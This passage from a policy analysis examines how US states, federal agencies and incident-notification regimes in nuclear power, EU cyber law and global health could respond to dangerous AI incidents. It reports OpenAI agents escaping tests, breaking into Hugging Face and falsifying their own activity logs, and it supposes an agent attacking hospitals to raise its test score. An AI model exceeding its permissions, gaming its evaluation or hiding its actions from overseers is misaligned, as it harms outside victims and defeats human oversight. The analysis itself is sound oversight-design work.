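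The companies will eventually cover the office's running costs. If five large developers split $10.4 million equally, each would pay just over $2 million, about twice the maximum penalty for a first failure to report. The number of companies is a guess and the yearly cost may differ, but charging the companies gives the office funding that grows with its work.

The office's registration portal opened in November, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January to register, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Large developers must also submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A worrying assessment from the first week of January might therefore not reach the office until the end of April.

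In New York, a new research centre at Binghamton University will also test advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' safety frameworks. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. It could therefore do little about an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

On 17 November, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act (Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026)). Ten days later, the unit was still looking for lawyers, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul is also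 considering emergency switches for models that go out of control, but she has not yet proposed anything as detailed as California's plan for shutdown orders.

New York will probably have a working office in January, but it is much less clear whether it will have someone on duty at night who can understand a report about an escaped AI agent.

In Illinois, the attorney general, who can sue, will receive reports at the same time as the officials who coordinate emergency responses. The Paypers says the law takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine dates the reporting duty to 2028, so the audits may give officials useful information before the first reports arrive.

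### Emergency declarations

A governor's emergency powers are much stronger than anything in the reporting laws. Under California's Emergency Services Act, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency when a disaster or "extreme peril" to people and property is likely to overwhelm a single city or county. A local government must also have asked for help, or the governor must find that local authorities can't cope.

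The Act's examples of emergencies include fire, flood, epidemic and, since 2018, "cyberterrorism". An AI agent's attack on hospitals to improve its test score may not count as cyberterrorism, but the list is only illustrative, so the attack could still qualify. A written proclamation takes effect at once, without a judge's approval. The governor can then use the state's police powers in the affected area and issue orders that have the force of law. Governor Newsom used these powers in March 2020 to close most workplaces during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the Act can reach private businesses.

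A governor's general power over disasters could arguably also support an order to disconnect an AI model. The order would have to survive a challenge from the company, which would argue that this power doesn't extend to switching off a product used around the world. Disobeying the order is a misdemeanour punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in jail, or both. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but the risk of jail might deter its executives.

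New York's Executive Law lists a "cyber event" among the possible causes of a disaster and lets the governor declare an emergency even when the disaster is only imminent, provided that local governments can't respond adequately. But the declaration mainly lets the governor direct state agencies and temporarily suspend laws that would hinder the response. In 2020 the legislature also let Governor Andrew Cuomo issue directives, which he used to close businesses, but it withdrew that power the next year. An order to an AI company would therefore have a weaker legal basis in New York than in California.

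American officials have declared emergencies over computer attacks. Colorado did so in 2018 after ransomware hit its transport department, Louisiana in 2019 after attacks on school systems, and the city of Oakland in 2023 after an attack on its network. These declarations brought in specialists, equipment and money to help the victims recover. They did not order a software company to turn anything off, so using an emergency declaration against an AI developer would probably be new.

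In the water utility example, an emergency declaration would add little before 8 a.m. because the problem affects one utility, whose staff can switch to manual control without the governor's permission. The governor would have a much stronger case for a declaration if the agent were inside fifty utilities and its developer refused to disconnect it. California's request for a specific shutdown power suggests that officials would rather not rely on the general emergency power.

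Neither reporting law requires anyone to tell the governor about a dangerous incident. Cal OES should be able to do so easily because it is part of the governor's office. New York's office would have to go through the head of its department.

### Court orders

Courts do not need a new AI law to order a company to stop an activity. In California, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order before a full hearing, even without notice if great or irreparable harm would occur before the company could be notified and heard. The state would have to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than the order. In New York, the attorney general can give five days' notice and ask a court to stop a business's repeated fraud or illegal conduct.

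Courts have issued orders against software before its operators could respond. In February 2010, for example, a federal judge in Virginia granted Microsoft an order cutting off 277 internet addresses that controlled Waledac, a network of hijacked computers. A state would not have time to prepare evidence in advance, as Microsoft did, but unlike Microsoft, it would have a report in which the AI company itself describes the danger.

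The California attorney general's case against Uber and Lyft is a less encouraging example. He and three cities sued in May 2020 over how the companies classified their drivers. After 97 days, a San Francisco judge ordered the companies to change the classification, but an appeals court suspended the order before it took effect. The court had less reason to hurry because the case was about employment rather than danger, but the case still shows how a large technology company can delay enforcement by fighting in court.

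### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach has moved at a similar pace. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its role and 126 days after the attack ended.

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| August | A coalition of state attorneys general demands answers from OpenAI |
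| September | Bonta announces an investigation |
| September or October | Bonta's office serves a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues |

The coalition included Pennsylvania (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates it to October.

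The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it developed and tested models, and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and argues that the possible damage outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. OpenAI objects to being singled out. No court has ruled on either claim.

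Neither claim depends on an incident report, which helps the state because Cal OES had concluded that the breach didn't require one. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, so the state could in principle use a violation of SB 53 to support that claim, but accounts of the lawsuit don't mention such a violation. Public nuisance law also partly addresses the Institute for Law & AI's concern about incidents that violate no AI statute, because it is based on harm to the public. It is less clear whether it covers a risk that has so far damaged mainly one company.

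California's most important demand is a court order that changes how OpenAI works. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the lawsuit would force the company to install monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also seeks penalties and profits, and wants OpenAI to restore any money or property it gained through unfair competition.

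The attack had ended before the public heard of it, and four months is a reasonable time for Bonta's office to investigate and sue a company of this size. He might have gone to court much sooner if agents had still been attacking someone in August. But his office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents. If his office can't get those answers with a subpoena in a month or more, officials who rely on court procedure during an emergency will be working mostly from what the company chooses to tell them.

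Legal 500 reports that a few other states have sued or are considering lawsuits over AI agents that entered outside websites, generally under consumer protection law. In New York, Attorney General James has said she could also use the state's data-security law and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

### Passing a report to federal agencies

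California and New York can send a report to the federal government but don't have to, and their reporting laws can't require a federal agency to respond. The Institute for Law & AI wrote in early 2026 that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

A report to a state could also lead federal agencies to use other powers, such as export controls to halt a model. The White House did this to two Anthropic models in June after a disputed warning from Amazon.

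The federal cybersecurity agency CISA can order emergency measures within a day, but only for federal civilian agencies. On 13 December 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds' network-management software, CISA ordered those agencies to disconnect the affected products by noon the next day. It could not order a private hospital or a city water utility to do the same.

The FBI can remotely access private computers with a judge's warrant. In April 2021 it removed malicious code from hundreds of American servers running Microsoft Exchange without first asking their owners. Officials could try the same method against copies of an escaped agent on rented servers in the United States. They would need probable cause that a crime had occurred, which may be difficult to establish if no human meant the agent to break in. The Exchange operation also came more than five weeks after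 Microsoft disclosed the weaknesses, and by then many owners had cleaned their own servers.

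## What happens in sectors where a notification starts a response

The operator of an American nuclear plant has 15 minutes to declare an emergency and 15 more to tell the local officials who can order an evacuation. Those officials already have a response plan. EU cyber law and the international rules on disease outbreaks work more slowly and leave the recipient more choice, but they also give the recipient something to do when a notice arrives. All three systems can require notice before anyone is hurt.

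| System | What triggers the notice | Deadline | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Plant conditions pass a level agreed in advance | 15 minutes to declare, then 15 to tell state and local agencies | Follow a prepared plan and decide promptly whether to alert the public |
| EU cyber law (NIS2) | An incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification | Reply, where possible within 24 hours, and give advice if asked |
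| International Health Regulations | An event that may become an international health emergency | 24 hours after the government assesses the event | Help if the country asks, and decide whether to declare an emergency |

### Nuclear plants

Every American nuclear plant has a list of "emergency action levels". These are conditions, such as a certain pressure inside the reactor's containment building, that determine which of four classes of emergency operators declare. From mildest to most severe, the classes are "unusual event", "alert", "site area emergency" and "general emergency". Under the federal rule, which CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 50* reproduces as it stood in August 2026, a plant's owner must agree on the first set of levels with state and local governments and get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The owner and the governments then review the levels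 every year.

The first 15 minutes start when operators have readings showing that the plant has passed a threshold. They may not use this time to avoid a declaration by fixing the problem. AI companies face the same temptation to fix a problem instead of reporting it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. It repaired the service and resumed its tests two days later. Under a rule like the nuclear one, the repair would not have removed the duty to notify.

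A nuclear power plant that declares an emergency calls state and local agencies before it calls its own regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The federal regulation *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the plant to call the NRC immediately afterwards, and within an hour of declaring the emergency. For an alert or anything worse, the plant must also switch on a data link to the NRC within that hour. It must then immediately report any worsening and any plant behaviour its staff do not understand. By contrast, the EU's Code of Practice for AI allows up to four weeks between updates.

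The duty to respond comes from the licensing rules. *§ 50.47 Emergency plans* (eCFR) bars the NRC from issuing a reactor's first operating licence unless it finds "reasonable assurance" that adequate protective measures can and will be taken in an emergency. State and local plans must rely on the plant's information when officials choose the minimum first steps, so officials don't have to investigate the reactor before acting. Each main response organisation needs staff at all hours, regular exercises and a prepared range of actions, such as evacuation or telling people to stay indoors. Officials still decide whether to warn the public, but the plant must show that they can make that decision promptly.

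These rules followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators took almost three hours to declare an emergency. According to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, by the industry's trade association, NEI, there has been no general emergency, the highest class, since the present criteria were introduced. This is good news about the reactors, but it also means that no plant has had to use that class in a real emergency.

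The evidence on notification comes from drills and smaller events. When an earthquake shook the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia in August 2011, operators declared an alert 12 minutes later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also long scored plants on how accurately and promptly they classify and report emergencies, mostly in drills, and gives closer attention to those that score below 90%. Drills probably make the system look better than it is, because staff often know that one is coming.

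The rules may soon become looser. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting every reactor use a more flexible kind of emergency planning, now open mainly to small and unusual designs. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that the proposal would keep the "reasonable assurance" test but relax some detailed requirements on exercises, alert systems and changes to plans. As of 1 September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reports that a separate proposal would change how plants report non-emergency events.

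NRC staff have also proposed cutting inspections. Together with changes the agency has already approved, their plan would reduce yearly inspection hours by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245, and emergency preparedness is one of the areas affected (American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*).

### EU cyber law

NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive for organisations such as hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers. These organisations must report an incident if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption or financial loss to themselves or considerable damage to others. A hospital that finds an intruder in its network may therefore have to report the intrusion even if no machine has failed.

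An organisation must send the early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. The warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries, according to the text quoted in AuditFront's *NIS2 Art.23.4a*. The recitals reproduced in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* limit the warning to the information needed to make the recipient aware of the incident. Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, tells organisations they can send it before they know the impact. The organisation must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and a final report is due one month after that notification.

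Under NIS 2, notifications usually go to a national cyber-response team (a CSIRT). The team must reply without undue delay, and within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice on limiting the damage (Advisera, *NIS 2 Chapter 4 Article 23*). It must also provide further technical support on request. None of the AI reporting duties gives the company or the victim a right to such a reply.

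The words "where possible" weaken the duty to reply. An organisation that takes the full 24 hours to send its warning and then waits another 24 for the reply gets advice two days after it noticed the attack. That is too late for an attack that lasts six hours, unless someone phones sooner.

NIS2 is a good example of how to write a duty to reply, but it is hard to tell yet how well the system works. Member states had until October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so. No public study appears to measure how often the teams reply within a day, or whether their advice shortens attacks.

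### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of dangerous outbreaks. The latest amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Governments could opt out of them.

A government assesses an event by asking whether its health impact is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If any two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO. In the amended text published by the Council of the EU, the notice is due "within 24 hours of assessment" and covers every event that "may constitute" an international emergency.

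The assessment itself could cause a long delay, as a company's internal review could under California's AI law. Under the Regulations, governments are therefore expected to be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours.

WHO and each government must have contact points that the other can reach at all times, and governments confirm their contact details every year. WHO must assist a country that asks for help. WHO's director-general decides whether an event is an international emergency but has no deadline for deciding, and the recommendations that follow the decision are not binding.

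*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers 296 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019. Outbreaks took a median of 8 days to come to the national authorities' attention (in the 184 cases with usable dates), and reports then took a median of 3 more days to reach WHO (232 cases). In a quarter of cases, the second step took 9 days or more.

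| Median delay | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case to detection | 14 days | 7 days | 4 days |
| Detection to notification of WHO | 1 day | 3 days | 4 days |
| First case to end of outbreak | 131 days | 67 days | 45 days |

Detection became ten days faster, but notification became three days slower, possibly because governments that hear of an outbreak earlier need longer to confirm it. The figures do not show how many governments broke the 24-hour rule, because the study counts from detection and the 24 hours start only after the assessment.

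The fall in the length of outbreaks is less certain. After the researchers adjusted for differences between countries and diseases, outbreaks in 2018 ended significantly faster than those in 2017, but outbreaks in 2019 did not. Several of the researchers also worked for WHO, whose programme they were assessing.

The most useful finding for AI law is that a lower threshold for raising an alarm may lead to earlier detection. Outbreaks spread by food or water were detected in a median of 2 days, compared with 28 days for outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases. Impouma and colleagues suggest that this is partly because one confirmed case of cholera counts as an outbreak, whereas authorities wait for several cases of most vaccine-preventable diseases. Cholera also makes people ill quickly, so the threshold does not fully explain the difference.

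An early notice does not help much if the response is slow. *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010*, a review of outbreaks in countries with weak governments, gives a median of 29 days from the start of an outbreak to its detection, based on 16 outbreaks. It took a median of 7 days from detection to begin an investigation, 23 to confirm the disease and 55 to begin emergency vaccination. The medians for the later steps are based on very few outbreaks, but a government that responds this slowly would gain little from reporting to WHO faster.

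The West African Ebola epidemic shows that a notification can reach the right office and still not lead to a timely response. Guinea had notified WHO by 23 March 2014, and WHO soon sent experts. But the director-general did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, 138 days later, when more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's performance in 2015 found that the delay was unjustifiable and that WHO lacked the capacity and culture for emergency work. WHO set up its Health Emergencies Programme in 2016 in response to the epidemic.

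WHO had round-the-clock contacts, a legal definition and a notice from the government concerned, but it had no deadline for deciding what the notice meant and too few people ready to act on it. Cal OES and the EU's AI Office have no such deadline either.

### What AI law could copy

The nuclear system's most useful idea is to settle the response before the emergency. AI developers, regulators and cyber-response teams could agree on a short list of conditions that an engineer can observe, and attach a first step to each. An invented version, with four classes like those for reactors, might look like this:

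| Class | Condition | First step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent reaches the internet without permission, and the company has cut it off | An official reads the report in office hours |
| 2 | Agents take administrator-level control of a system inside the company | The test stays paused until someone independent has checked the repairs |
| 3 | An agent is inside another organisation's system | A cyber-response team calls that organisation at once |
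| 4 | An agent controls equipment that people's safety depends on, or copies are running that the company cannot stop | The team also warns similar organisations, and an official with emergency powers joins the call |

In the water utility example, the engineer sees the agent in the control system at 2.20 a.m., which makes the incident class 4. Under the nuclear time limits, the company would declare the emergency by 2.35 and the response team would know by 2.50. The utility would then have about five hours to switch to manual control before the badly treated water reached homes. Under the NIS2 limits, the early warning might not arrive until the next night.

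The events of 5 July at OpenAI would have been class 2. Officials would have heard about them six days before the agents entered Hugging Face, and the company could not have resumed the tests on 7 July without an independent check, though the check might not have found the remaining weakness.

Separate classes would also keep minor reports from burying urgent ones. A company might still choose too low a class, but it would have to misdescribe what its own logs record, which is harder to excuse than a generous reading of "materially increased catastrophic risk".

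OpenAI already aims to notice and pause suspicious activity within about an hour, so a half-hour limit may be less unrealistic for a software company than it sounds. A law could start with a one-hour limit for classes 3 and 4 and shorten it if drills went well.

Two smaller nuclear rules would be easy to adopt. The first requires plants and local agencies to have a way to authenticate emergency messages. This would have helped in Australia, where OpenAI's warning sat in an inbox known for hoaxes. The second requires regular drills, which would show whether anyone answers the phone outside working hours before a real emergency happens.

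### What does not carry over

Reactor operators have instruments that measure the danger fairly directly, and engineers have studied for decades how reactors fail. AI developers mostly have logs, which the AI systems they monitor can falsify, as OpenAI's agents did with parts of their activity logs. Any list of conditions for declaring an emergency would also miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of yet. Officials would have to update the list much more often than once a year, and an engineer would need to be able to declare an emergency on her own judgment.

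A nuclear plant also has a better idea than an AI developer of where an accident would do harm. The main emergency zone around a large reactor extends about ten miles, so the plant knows which officials to call and can practise with them. An escaped AI agent can attack a hospital on another continent. A developer can't rehearse with every possible victim, but it could rehearse with the national cyber-response teams, which already know the hospitals and utilities in their own countries.

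Under NIS2, those teams reply to the organisation that sent the warning. It is normally the victim, so the reply reaches the people who need help. When an AI agent escapes, the sender is the company the attack comes from, so a reply does not reach the victim. An AI law modelled on NIS2 should therefore require the teams to contact the victim as well as the sender.

WHO's position is the most like an AI regulator's, because it depends on reports from governments that may have reasons not to make them. A country that reports an outbreak can lose tourists and trade, much as an AI company that reports an escape can lose customers or face a lawsuit. WHO has dealt with this partly by checking unofficial reports instead of waiting for official notices. *Rumors of disease in the global village* describes how WHO staff did this in the late 1990s, usually within 48 hours for important reports. When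 they later reassessed 62 events they had checked but left off their list of outbreaks, they found none of international importance. The Regulations now let WHO ask a government about an unofficial report and require the government to give a first reply within 24 hours.

AI law could give regulators the same right. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, an official with that right could have asked each of the few frontier developers to search its records and answer by the next day. OpenAI might then have found the stolen login details on 17 July instead of 20 July. The attack was already over, but OpenAI was still running the model that had done most of the damage.

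A company could still lie, or search badly because it kept poor logs, but AI regulators would be better able than WHO to deal with that. WHO cannot fine a government for a false answer or send inspectors without its consent. The European Commission can already fine a provider of general-purpose models for giving it false information, and can demand access to the model.
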